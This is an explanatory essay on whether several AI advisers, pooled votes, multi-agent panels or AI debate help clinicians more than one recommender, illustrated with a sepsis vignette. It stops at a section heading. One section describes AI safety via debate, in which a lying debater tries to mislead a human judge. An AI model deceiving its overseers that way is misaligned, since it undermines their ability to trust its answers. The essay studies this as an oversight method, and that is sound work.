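# Do several AI advisers, or AI debate, improve clinicians' decisions more than a single AI recommender?

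## The question, and the systems being compared

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Simple examples are a rule in the electronic record that warns when two drugs interact and an electrocardiograph that prints its own reading of the heart trace. A laboratory analyzer supplies a number for the physician to interpret, whereas current AI systems supply the interpretation itself, as a suggested diagnosis or a risk estimate (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The simplest design is a single recommender, which gives the clinician one answer from one model. But large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, make it easy to ask several models, to let copies of a model discuss a case, or to have them argue opposite sides of it. The question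 is whether clinicians decide better with several such advisers than with one, and whether having several gives more protection when the advice is wrong.

### One patient, five screens

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with critical care physicians that used six cases written from the records of real intensive-care patients. One patient, given the pseudonym Margaret Kim, is a previously healthy 63-year-old woman with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her infection began in a kidney. She has had antibiotics and one litre of intravenous fluid. Her blood pressure is 71/53 and her heart rate is 103. Her blood oxygen is good without extra oxygen, but she looks slightly short of breath, and the physician can hear faint crackles low in her lungs. Her laboratory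 results are not back yet.

A written case like this, used in an experiment in place of a live patient, is called a vignette. The physician reads it and chooses a plan for the next four hours, covering fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove some) and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels (none, one or several). A few plans are conditional, such as giving a little fluid first and a vasopressor only if she does not respond. Her low blood pressure is a reason to give more fluid, but the crackles may mean that fluid is already collecting in her lungs, in which case more could be harmful.

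The patient comes from the study; the advice on the five screens below is made up for illustration.

A single recommender shows the physician one treatment plan, such as "more than 1 litre of fluid, no vasopressor". In the experiment, a screen of this type showed the plan with the lowest predicted risk of death, with an explanation that the estimate came from 100 similar past patients. It did not show the second-best plan, so a physician could not tell whether the recommended plan's predicted risk was much lower or nearly the same.

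Pooling uses a vote, average or merged ranking to combine answers from several sources that do not exchange information. Suppose three models from different developers read Ms. Kim's record, and two choose fluid while one chooses a vasopressor. A majority vote yields fluid, and the designer decides whether the physician sees only "fluid" or also "2 of 3". *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter design for radiology, in which a diagnosis appears only if the models agree, and any disagreement sends the case to a radiologist. Under that rule, Ms. Kim's physician would get no recommendation and would learn only that the models disagreed.

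When the task is diagnosis, each source usually supplies a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings. For the crackles, one model might put excess fluid first, then lung injury from the sepsis, then pneumonia. Another might put pneumonia first. Pooling merges the two rankings into one.

An AI panel consists of several AI agents, often copies of one model in different roles, that read each other's answers before the panel gives a final answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers typically model medical panels on a hospital case conference. They assign specialist roles, collect an opinion from each agent and combine the opinions into a joint decision. In Ms. Kim's case, an "intensive care" agent might begin by favouring a vasopressor, read the opinions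 of a "kidney" agent and an "infection" agent, and drop its objection to more fluid. The physician then reads "After discussion, the team recommends more than 1 litre of fluid." This looks like better evidence than one model's opinion, and it may be, but the physician cannot tell from the screen whether it is a false consensus, meaning agreement that does not come from independent checking of the evidence.

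In a debate, AI agents argue for different answers, and a person or another model judges. If the physician is the judge, she sees two opposing cases on the screen. One agent writes that Ms. Kim has had only a litre of fluid so far and that her blood pressure is dangerously low. The other writes that she is already short of breath and that a vasopressor would raise her blood pressure without adding to the fluid in her lungs. If a model is the judge, the physician may see only the verdict, on a screen much like the panel's.

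The last arrangement keeps the single recommendation and uses other models only to produce a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered trial plan from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes one version. The physician sees ChatGPT's recommendation alongside ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and a colour showing three models' average confidence in that recommendation. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is above that accuracy but below 100%, and green means it is 100%. Ms. Kim's physician might therefore see "more than 1 litre of fluid" next to a red light, which would be a reason to look again but would not tell the physician that the alternative is the vasopressor.

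Offering more options is different from adding more advisers. In the sepsis experiment, one group of physicians saw two or three plans side by side, but every plan came from the same model and the same store of past patients, so a flaw in either could affect the whole list. This is an example of correlated errors, in which different advisers make mistakes on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Copies of one model in different roles seem especially prone to this problem. Models from different developers may be less prone to it, but that isn't guaranteed.

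### Following wrong advice, and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even against other evidence. It takes two forms.

An error of commission is following wrong advice. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. The system gives a 76% chance of condition A, a 13% chance of condition B, and an 11% chance of eight other conditions combined. Condition A fits the history reasonably well, and the doctor believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist, so she starts the treatment for A. The patient has one of the eight unlikely conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. Her mistake is understandable because, as Holm and his co-authors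 remark, overruling the system may feel to her much like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

An error of omission is a failure to act because no prompt came. For example, a physician orders a dangerous combination of drugs, the prescribing software that normally warns about such combinations shows no alert, and the order goes through. These errors matter when comparing one adviser with several. A second adviser can expose a wrong recommendation by disagreeing with it, but if three models all fail to mention a possible pneumonia, the physician may well feel more reassured than if only one model had been consulted.

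*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) defines two further terms by what people decide, whatever their reasons. Over-reliance is the rate at which people's decisions match the AI's answer when that answer is wrong, and under-reliance is the rate at which they differ from it when it is right. A physician who gave Ms. Kim two litres of fluid without ever looking at the AI's advice would still add to the over-reliance rate if the AI had wrongly recommended the same treatment. To measure how much of the matching the advice caused, researchers need either a group that decides without AI or a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice.

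### Three outcomes that studies measure

A study may report the accuracy of an AI system alone, the accuracy of a physician who uses it, or the effect on patients. Headlines tend to fail to distinguish between these results.

The first is the easiest to measure, since researchers need only run the system on cases with known answers and count how many it gets right. For the second, they need physicians and a standard for a good decision. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had physicians score AI-only answers and clinicians' answers on the same 19-point scheme, which covers the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each entry, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Sivaraman and colleagues asked five experienced intensive-care physicians, who saw no AI output, to rate every possible plan for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most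 likely to help), then counted how often participants picked a top-rated plan.

It is tempting to assume that a more accurate system must produce more accurate physicians. A little arithmetic shows why it need not. Take a decision with only two possible answers, and let *a* be the accuracy of the AI, *o* the rate of over-reliance and *u* the rate of under-reliance. The physician is right either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

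physician's accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Suppose one system is right 90% of the time, but physicians reject 30% of its right answers and accept 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 67%. A second system is right only 80% of the time, but physicians reject 10% of its right answers and accept 40% of its wrong ones, perhaps because its reasons are easier to check. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. These numbers are invented, but in general a less accurate system can lead to more accurate decisions. Evaluating the AI alone amounts to assuming that physicians accept every answer (*o* = 1 and *u* = 0).

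The same formula shows how protecting physicians from wrong advice can fail to improve their overall accuracy. If a warning halves over-reliance on the first system, from 60% to 30%, it adds only 3 percentage points to the physicians' accuracy, because wrong answers are rare. If the warning also makes them slightly more suspicious of right answers, and under-reliance rises from 30% to 34%, the whole gain is lost. The more accurate the AI, the smaller the rise in under-reliance needed to cancel the gain. The warning may still be useful, because the few errors it prevents might be the lethal ones, and a plain count of right decisions gives them no extra weight. But it is hard to judge from a fall in over-reliance whether decisions improved without also knowing the change in under-reliance.

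The formula simplifies real treatment decisions. Ms. Kim's physician has more than a dozen options, so rejecting a wrong plan does not guarantee finding a right one. A physician can also accept advice in part. For example, one who reads "more than 1 litre of fluid" may settle on half a litre, with a vasopressor if the blood pressure does not rise. That decision does not fit a count of advice followed or ignored, although the advice may well have influenced it.

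A good decision on a vignette does not establish what would happen to patients. The sepsis experiment used expert ratings as a substitute for survival, which nobody can observe when a plan is never carried out. On a ward, the physician can re-examine Ms. Kim after an hour and change course, a nurse may object, or the recommendation may arrive when the second litre is already running. To measure effects on care, researchers have to put the system into clinics, as in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns whole groups rather than individual patients. Even there, much of what researchers can count (prescriptions, new diagnoses, treatments started) is a step toward a patient's recovery rather than the recovery itself.

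### The comparison that would answer the question

A direct test would have each physician decide some cases with a single AI recommender and others with several AI advisers. The same cases would be used in both arrangements, randomly assigned for each physician so that no one saw a case twice. Physicians would also decide a further set of cases without AI to provide a baseline. The cases would have to include enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance and enough right advice to measure under-reliance. Some of the wrong advice should be unanimous, since that is where several advisers could do more harm than one.

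Several advisers may help because their combined answer is more often right, or because seeing them disagree makes the physician think. A two-arm trial comparing several advisers with a single recommender cannot separate these effects. A third arm could do so by showing the combined answer as if it came from a single recommender. Any gain in this arm over the ordinary single recommender would come from better advice, and any remaining difference between it and the several-adviser arm would come from the display. A fair comparison should also be budget-matched, meaning that the single model may use as much computation as the panel, for example by answering several times and taking the most common answer.

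Existing studies cover parts of this trial. Lu and colleagues gave some participants one AI's answer and others the same answer plus a second opinion, but the participants were lay people judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a clinical test in *CHORAL*, where 22 psychiatry clinicians compared a multi-agent system with a single-agent one. The task was to judge how a patient might fare before the next visit, using data such as sleep and phone use. However, the clinicians rated how well each system supported their reasoning, which doesn't measure how many of their decisions were correct.

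Other evidence concerns either the advice or the person who decides. Probability theory gives the conditions under which several advisers should be right more often than one, and tests on written cases measure whether pooled answers and AI panels achieve this. Audits of panel transcripts examine whether the agents' agreement is based on any checking. Experiments with lay people measure how a second opinion or an opposing argument changes their reliance on advice, and randomized trials have shown physicians multi-model warnings and lists of options. Observational studies follow systems in clinical use with real patients.

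## When several advisers should beat one, in theory

### Three independent advisers

The classic argument for asking several advisers is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of equally accurate members, each right more often than wrong. The members must also be independent, meaning that one member's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. Under those conditions, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

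Three advisers are enough to see how this works. Suppose that each is right 80% of the time, and that the question about Ms. Kim, the patient with sepsis, is simply whether to give her more than a litre of fluid. Because the advisers are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- All three are right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.
- Two are right and one is wrong: 3 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.384. The 3 is there because any of the three could be the one that is wrong.
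- One is right and two are wrong: 3 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.096.
- All three are wrong: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

The majority is right whenever at least two advisers are right, so its accuracy is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. That is almost 10 percentage points higher than one adviser's accuracy.

A physician who can see the votes also learns whether the advisers agree. They are unanimous in 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.520 of cases, and a unanimous answer is right 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula. If *K* independent advisers each have accuracy *p*, and *q* = 1 − *p*, their unanimous answer is right with probability 1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)^*K*). Here *q*/*p* is 1/4 and its cube is 1/64, so the probability is 64/65, which is the same 98.5%.

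When the vote is two to one, the majority is right 0.384 / 0.480 = 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. So the whole gain from asking three advisers comes from cases where they all agree.

Larger panels disagree more often, even when each adviser is usually right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A physician who treated every such split as a warning would distrust a lot of very good advice. A narrow majority is still a reason for doubt. With 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

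### When the advisers share their mistakes

Now suppose that in half of the cases one adviser in effect answers and the other two repeat it, perhaps because all three learned the same thing from the same source. In the other half they answer independently, as before. Each adviser is still right 80% of the time, so testing them one by one would not reveal the difference.

| Outcome | Independent cases | Shared-draw cases | Half of each |
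|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 80% | 65.6% |
| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 0% | 19.2% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 0% | 4.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 20% | 10.4% |

The last column is the average of the two before it. The majority is now right in 65.6% + 19.2% = 84.8% of cases, so the gain over one adviser shrinks from almost 10 points to less than 5. The advisers are unanimous in 65.6% + 10.4% = 76.0% of cases, and a unanimous answer is right 65.6 / 76.0 = 86.3% of the time.

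The bigger problem for a physician is that unanimous answers become less reliable. If she assumes that the advisers are independent, she expects about one in 65 unanimous answers to be wrong, but about one in seven are. The panel also looks more convincing because it agrees in 76% of cases instead of 52%. Adding more advisers would not help much. Accuracy stays at 80% in the half of cases where the advisers share a draw, so a panel of any size could not exceed 90% overall.

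Advisers can also fail together without copying anything, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each adviser is right 95% of the time on three-quarters of cases and 35% of the time on the atypical remaining quarter, which averages 80%. A majority vote of three is right 99.3% of the time on the ordinary cases but only 28.2% of the time on the atypical ones, or 81.5% overall. With nine advisers the overall figure is 79.3%, which is worse than one adviser, and it falls towards 75% as more are added. The theorem's effect reverses wherever each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding advisers there makes the majority less accurate. Atypical cases are probably the ones where a physician most wants a second opinion.

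The same thing happens when a developer asks one model a question many times and takes the most common answer. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of votes grows, accuracy levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most frequent answer is right. If its most frequent answer about Ms. Kim is wrong, asking a hundred times only makes that answer look more certain.

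### How often language models make the same mistake

To find out how independent real models are, researchers record which questions each model gets wrong and calculate the correlation between the errors. A correlation of 0 is what independent models would show, and a correlation of 1 means that two models always fail on the same questions. If the average correlation between pairs is ρ, a panel of *N* models is worth roughly

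*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the shared-draw example the correlation is 0.5, so the three advisers are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were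 wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent.

Some of those errors are debatable, since the annotators often disagreed with each other. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 votes.

Choosing models from different developers made little difference here. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeated answers from one model can be even more correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling* reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, so by the same formula even an unlimited number of answers would be equivalent to between one and two independent votes.

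Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied shared errors on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On a leaderboard of 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% they would have by choosing at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

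Kim and colleagues left out shared right answers, so these cannot have inflated the figures. This matters because two accurate models often agree anyway. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions by chance alone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced a measure that covers all the questions and subtracts this chance agreement. It also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. The models in all these studies have newer successors. If the trend has continued, the successors are better advisers individually, but their agreement is a weaker check than one would hope.

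Results from other subjects are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that a vote of twelve models did no better on 3,076 medical questions (88.0%) than the best single model (88.3%). A vote can do worse than its best member just because weaker models outvote it, so the legal and medical comparisons alone do not measure how correlated the models' errors are. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence from medicine, reporting that 13.4%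 of one system's unanimous answers to a set of medical exam questions were wrong.

*CGBench* (2025) provides a counterexample from clinical genetics, where models tended to fail on the same items but gave different wrong answers. Voting could not have corrected those answers, and on one task no model was right on 74.6% of the items. Still, a physician who saw each model's answer would have seen that they disagreed. The jury theorem doesn't cover this possibility because it applies to yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers are the same.

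Shared training data is the most obvious reason why models from competing companies would make the same mistakes. Developers draw on overlapping collections of web pages, books and scientific papers. If a guideline lowered the dose of a drug last spring, years of textbooks, lecture notes and exam questions still contain the old dose, and any model that learned from them is likely to repeat it. All of the models will also be weak on a rare disease that the literature barely describes.

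In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name two further causes. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's output, which can pass on the older model's mistakes. The other is developers' use of similar procedures to adjust a model's behaviour after the initial training. In tests of 18 models from six families, they found that models failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions could explain, but this result doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

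In a clinic, the patient's record is another source of shared error. If someone typed the wrong weight into it, three models with nothing else in common will all calculate from that number.

### Adding the physician

So far all of this concerns the advice. The physician's own accuracy depends on what she does with it:

final accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the advice is wrong),

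where *p* is the accuracy of the advice. This is a more general form of the earlier formula for over-reliance and under-reliance, and it also works when there are more than two options.

The following figures are invented. A single recommender is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.90), and the physician is right 95% of the time when the advice is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Her final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905. The hospital then replaces the recommender with a panel that is right 92% of the time. The physician is impressed that several agents agree, so her accuracy when the advice is wrong falls to 10%, while her accuracy when it is right stays at 95%. Her final accuracy is now 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.882, which is 2.3 percentage points lower than before, although the advice is 2 points more accurate.

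A real drop might well be smaller than the one from 50% to 10%. But with these figures, a drop from 50% to about 39% would be enough to cancel the benefit of the better advice.

We can combine this formula with the three advisers from before, again with invented figures for the physician. If she has one adviser that is 80% accurate and keeps the same habits as above, she is right 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86.0% of the time. With three advisers, she trusts them when they agree and thinks harder when they disagree. She is right 98% of the time when all three are right and 10% of the time when all three are wrong. When they split, she is right 88% of the time if the majority is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong.

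If the advisers are independent, her accuracy is

0.512 × 0.98 + 0.008 × 0.10 + 0.384 × 0.88 + 0.096 × 0.60 = 89.8%.

If they share a draw in half of the cases, it is

0.656 × 0.98 + 0.104 × 0.10 + 0.192 × 0.88 + 0.048 × 0.60 = 85.1%.

She behaves the same way in both calculations, but three advisers help her in one and leave her slightly worse off than a single adviser in the other. Even in that case, the majority is right more often than a single adviser (84.8% against 80%). Trusting a unanimous panel is sensible if its members are independent, but her screen doesn't show whether they are.

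### The argument for debate

Pooling works best when the advisers' errors are independent. Debate instead rewards each adviser for finding the other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks where a person could not reliably judge the answers unaided. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each gains by exposing the other's false statements.

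Their everyday example is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one chain of objections, rather than compare every possible destination.

A mathematical example shows why debate could let a weak judge settle a hard question. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check a million. One debater, Alice, gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the counts add up to her total but the total is wrong, at least one count must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same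 way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge checks.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge limited to quick calculations who watches two perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if doing so would take an astronomical number of steps. If the judge could only check a single proposed answer, they could settle the problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify.

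They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit. A clinical system could adopt this rule fairly easily by making each agent commit to a diagnosis before it argues.

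The central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting. The proof about PSPACE does not establish it for imperfect debaters, because it assumes that the debaters are perfect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes that assumption and describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even with limited computing time.

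### The assumptions, tried on patients

The original proposal uses debate mainly to train the agents, which can then answer questions without debating. A hospital can instruct two copies of a commercial model to argue opposite sides of a case, but they may never have had the training that is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy.

The judge also has to be able to check the claim that decides the dispute. A physician can look up Ms. Kim's last blood pressure in seconds, but she can't quickly check what a trial found in similar patients. If she already favours fluid, she may also accept a weak argument for it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call belief bias, and only experiments with human judges can measure how serious it is.

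Another assumption is that one line of argument can settle the question. This holds for the prime numbers but fits Ms. Kim's case poorly, because her crackles, her good oxygen level and the single litre she has had so far all bear on the decision and none is decisive. An agent that refutes one of these points has not shown that the others point the wrong way. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. They add that this needs experiments, because people are often poor at judging arguments from probability.

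Debate can also fail when the decisive fact is missing. It works only if the agents can show the judge the relevant evidence and the judge can trust it. As Irving and colleagues point out, two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. Suppose Ms. Kim has a weak heart, which another hospital found on a scan two years ago, but the result never reached her record. A large volume of fluid is then much riskier than it looks. Both agents read that she was previously healthy, and the one arguing for fluid has the better case on the available evidence. A physician who judges the debate carefully and fairly could choose the wrong plan even if both agents argued honestly.

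The proposal includes a partial remedy: the judge should reward an agent that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the claim that the question is too hard to answer. In Ms. Kim's case, an agent might win by arguing that nobody can choose safely without an ultrasound of her heart. That would be valuable because a physician can get the missing fact, which the judge in the theory cannot do. But the debate must let an agent argue "we can't tell yet", and a debate between "fluid" and "vasopressor" does not. The ultrasound also takes time, and a patient with a blood pressure of 71/53 may need treatment before it is done.

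Debate has a different weakness when both sides are wrong. Holm and his co-authors' patient with chest pain actually had one of eight conditions that the system had rated unlikely. If one agent must argue for condition A and the other for condition B, and neither is right, every flaw the physician finds in the case for A seems to support B. She might notice that both arguments are flawed and think of a third diagnosis herself, but the format doesn't encourage her to. In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so an agent could win by naming the condition that the other had missed.

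That only helps if at least one agent can think of it. Irving and colleagues want the two debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute, and they suggest using the same model for both. This makes the debate fair, but it also gives both sides the same gaps in knowledge. If the model overlooks a torn aorta as a cause of this patient's pain, both copies are likely to do so, and the physician will read good arguments for two wrong diagnoses.

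## Pooled answers and AI panels tested on written cases

Researchers have used written cases to test whether pooling and AI panels are more accurate than a single model in medicine.

### Merging ranked lists

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested pooling on 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and trainees practise on patient cases. Physicians, more than half of them residents, had already entered 40,762 differential diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same text to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses in order. The case writers supplied the correct answers, which an editorial board of licensed professionals had checked.

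A program can merge two lists of diagnoses only if it can recognize when different phrases mean the same disease. Zöller and colleagues used SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives each condition a code and lists its synonyms. Their program standardized spelling, plurals and acronyms, then looked for an entry with the same wording. This found a code for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it used a language model that turns phrases into numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and chose the entry with the closest numbers. For example, it matched "HIV disease" to "HIV infection (disorder)". On phrases that had an exact match, this second method picked the same code 99.4% of the time. It may do worse on the phrases that needed it, since those are harder to match.

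The program then gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a source's list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It multiplied the points by that source's weight, added them across sources and sorted the diagnoses by their totals.

For example, suppose two models list possible causes of Ms. Kim's crackles, and all lists have equal weight. The first model lists excess fluid, lung injury and pneumonia, in that order. The second lists pneumonia, then excess fluid. Excess fluid gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 points, pneumonia gets 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, and lung injury gets 0.5, so excess fluid ranks first in the merged list. If a physician adds a list that contains only pneumonia, pneumonia rises to 2.33 points and ranks first.

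The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the merged lists on the rest. A source gained weight for each correct diagnosis, and more if others in the group had missed it. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had answered only a few cases. With equal weights, the pooled lists were usually somewhat less accurate but still generally beat individuals. To get the extra accuracy, a hospital would need a record of how often each source had been right.

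The five models' pooled list clearly beat each individual model when a list counted as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in its top five entries. When only the first entry counted, the pooled list was about as good as the best single model. Pooling could therefore help a physician who reads the whole list. A physician who sees only the top answer would do about as well with the best single model, provided someone knows which model that is. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) had earlier found that merging models' lists improved diagnostic accuracy on 200 vignettes from the same platform.

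### Adding a model to a group of physicians

Zöller and colleagues also merged the models' lists with the physicians'. Adding one model to a single physician, or to a group of up to five, improved accuracy. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. A group gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

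Adding one physician also improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. This is possible because physicians and models make different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, most often in first place. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when both were wrong. These correlated errors suggest that the most useful second source for a language model may be a physician rather than another language model.

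But the physicians in these groups each wrote a list without seeing any AI output, and a program merged the lists. A physician who reads the model's list first may no longer provide an independent opinion, so the gain could shrink or disappear.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people an AI system's advice with having them answer separately from it. In its "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI system answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers simulated this with stored answers, trying every possible pair of people, and compared the results with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice. Four of the datasets involved medical diagnosis, including two of dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions. Keeping the answers separate gave higher accuracy than showing people the advice. The tree came closer to the AI's accuracy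 in cases where advised people did worse than the AI alone, and exceeded it by a wider margin where they did better.

This procedure requires a second clinician whenever the first clinician and the AI disagree. If they make the same mistake, the procedure won't catch it, because it accepts answers they agree on without further review.

Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect, because the platform chooses cases for their teaching value and probably has too few routine ones. The models are also old. When one model is much stronger than the others, they have fewer of its errors to correct, and in the more recent test described earlier, a vote of twelve models on medical questions did no better than the best single model.

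### Five roles for one model

A vignette that contains the whole record is easier to diagnose than a real patient, because someone has already decided which questions to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a test that leaves those decisions to the diagnostician. They used it to evaluate the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), an AI panel whose members are all the same model.

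The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician, who may be a person or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One patient is a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil have not improved with antibiotics. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the published case has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper generates one that fits the rest of the case. An early version replied "not available" instead, but this hinted at which lines of inquiry would not lead to the diagnosis. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the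 patient's treatment would be largely the same. The evaluation also adds up the estimated cost, counting $300 for each visit plus the price of every test.

MAI-DxO gives one model five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
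- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After each structured discussion, the panel agrees to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. If it asks a question or orders a test, it reads the Gatekeeper's reply and discusses the case again, until it is confident enough to give a diagnosis.

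In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 model fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. When the same model played the five roles, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison within the hospital in the first round. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the system, so it doesn't show how often the roles make such a difference.

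### The panel against the same model alone

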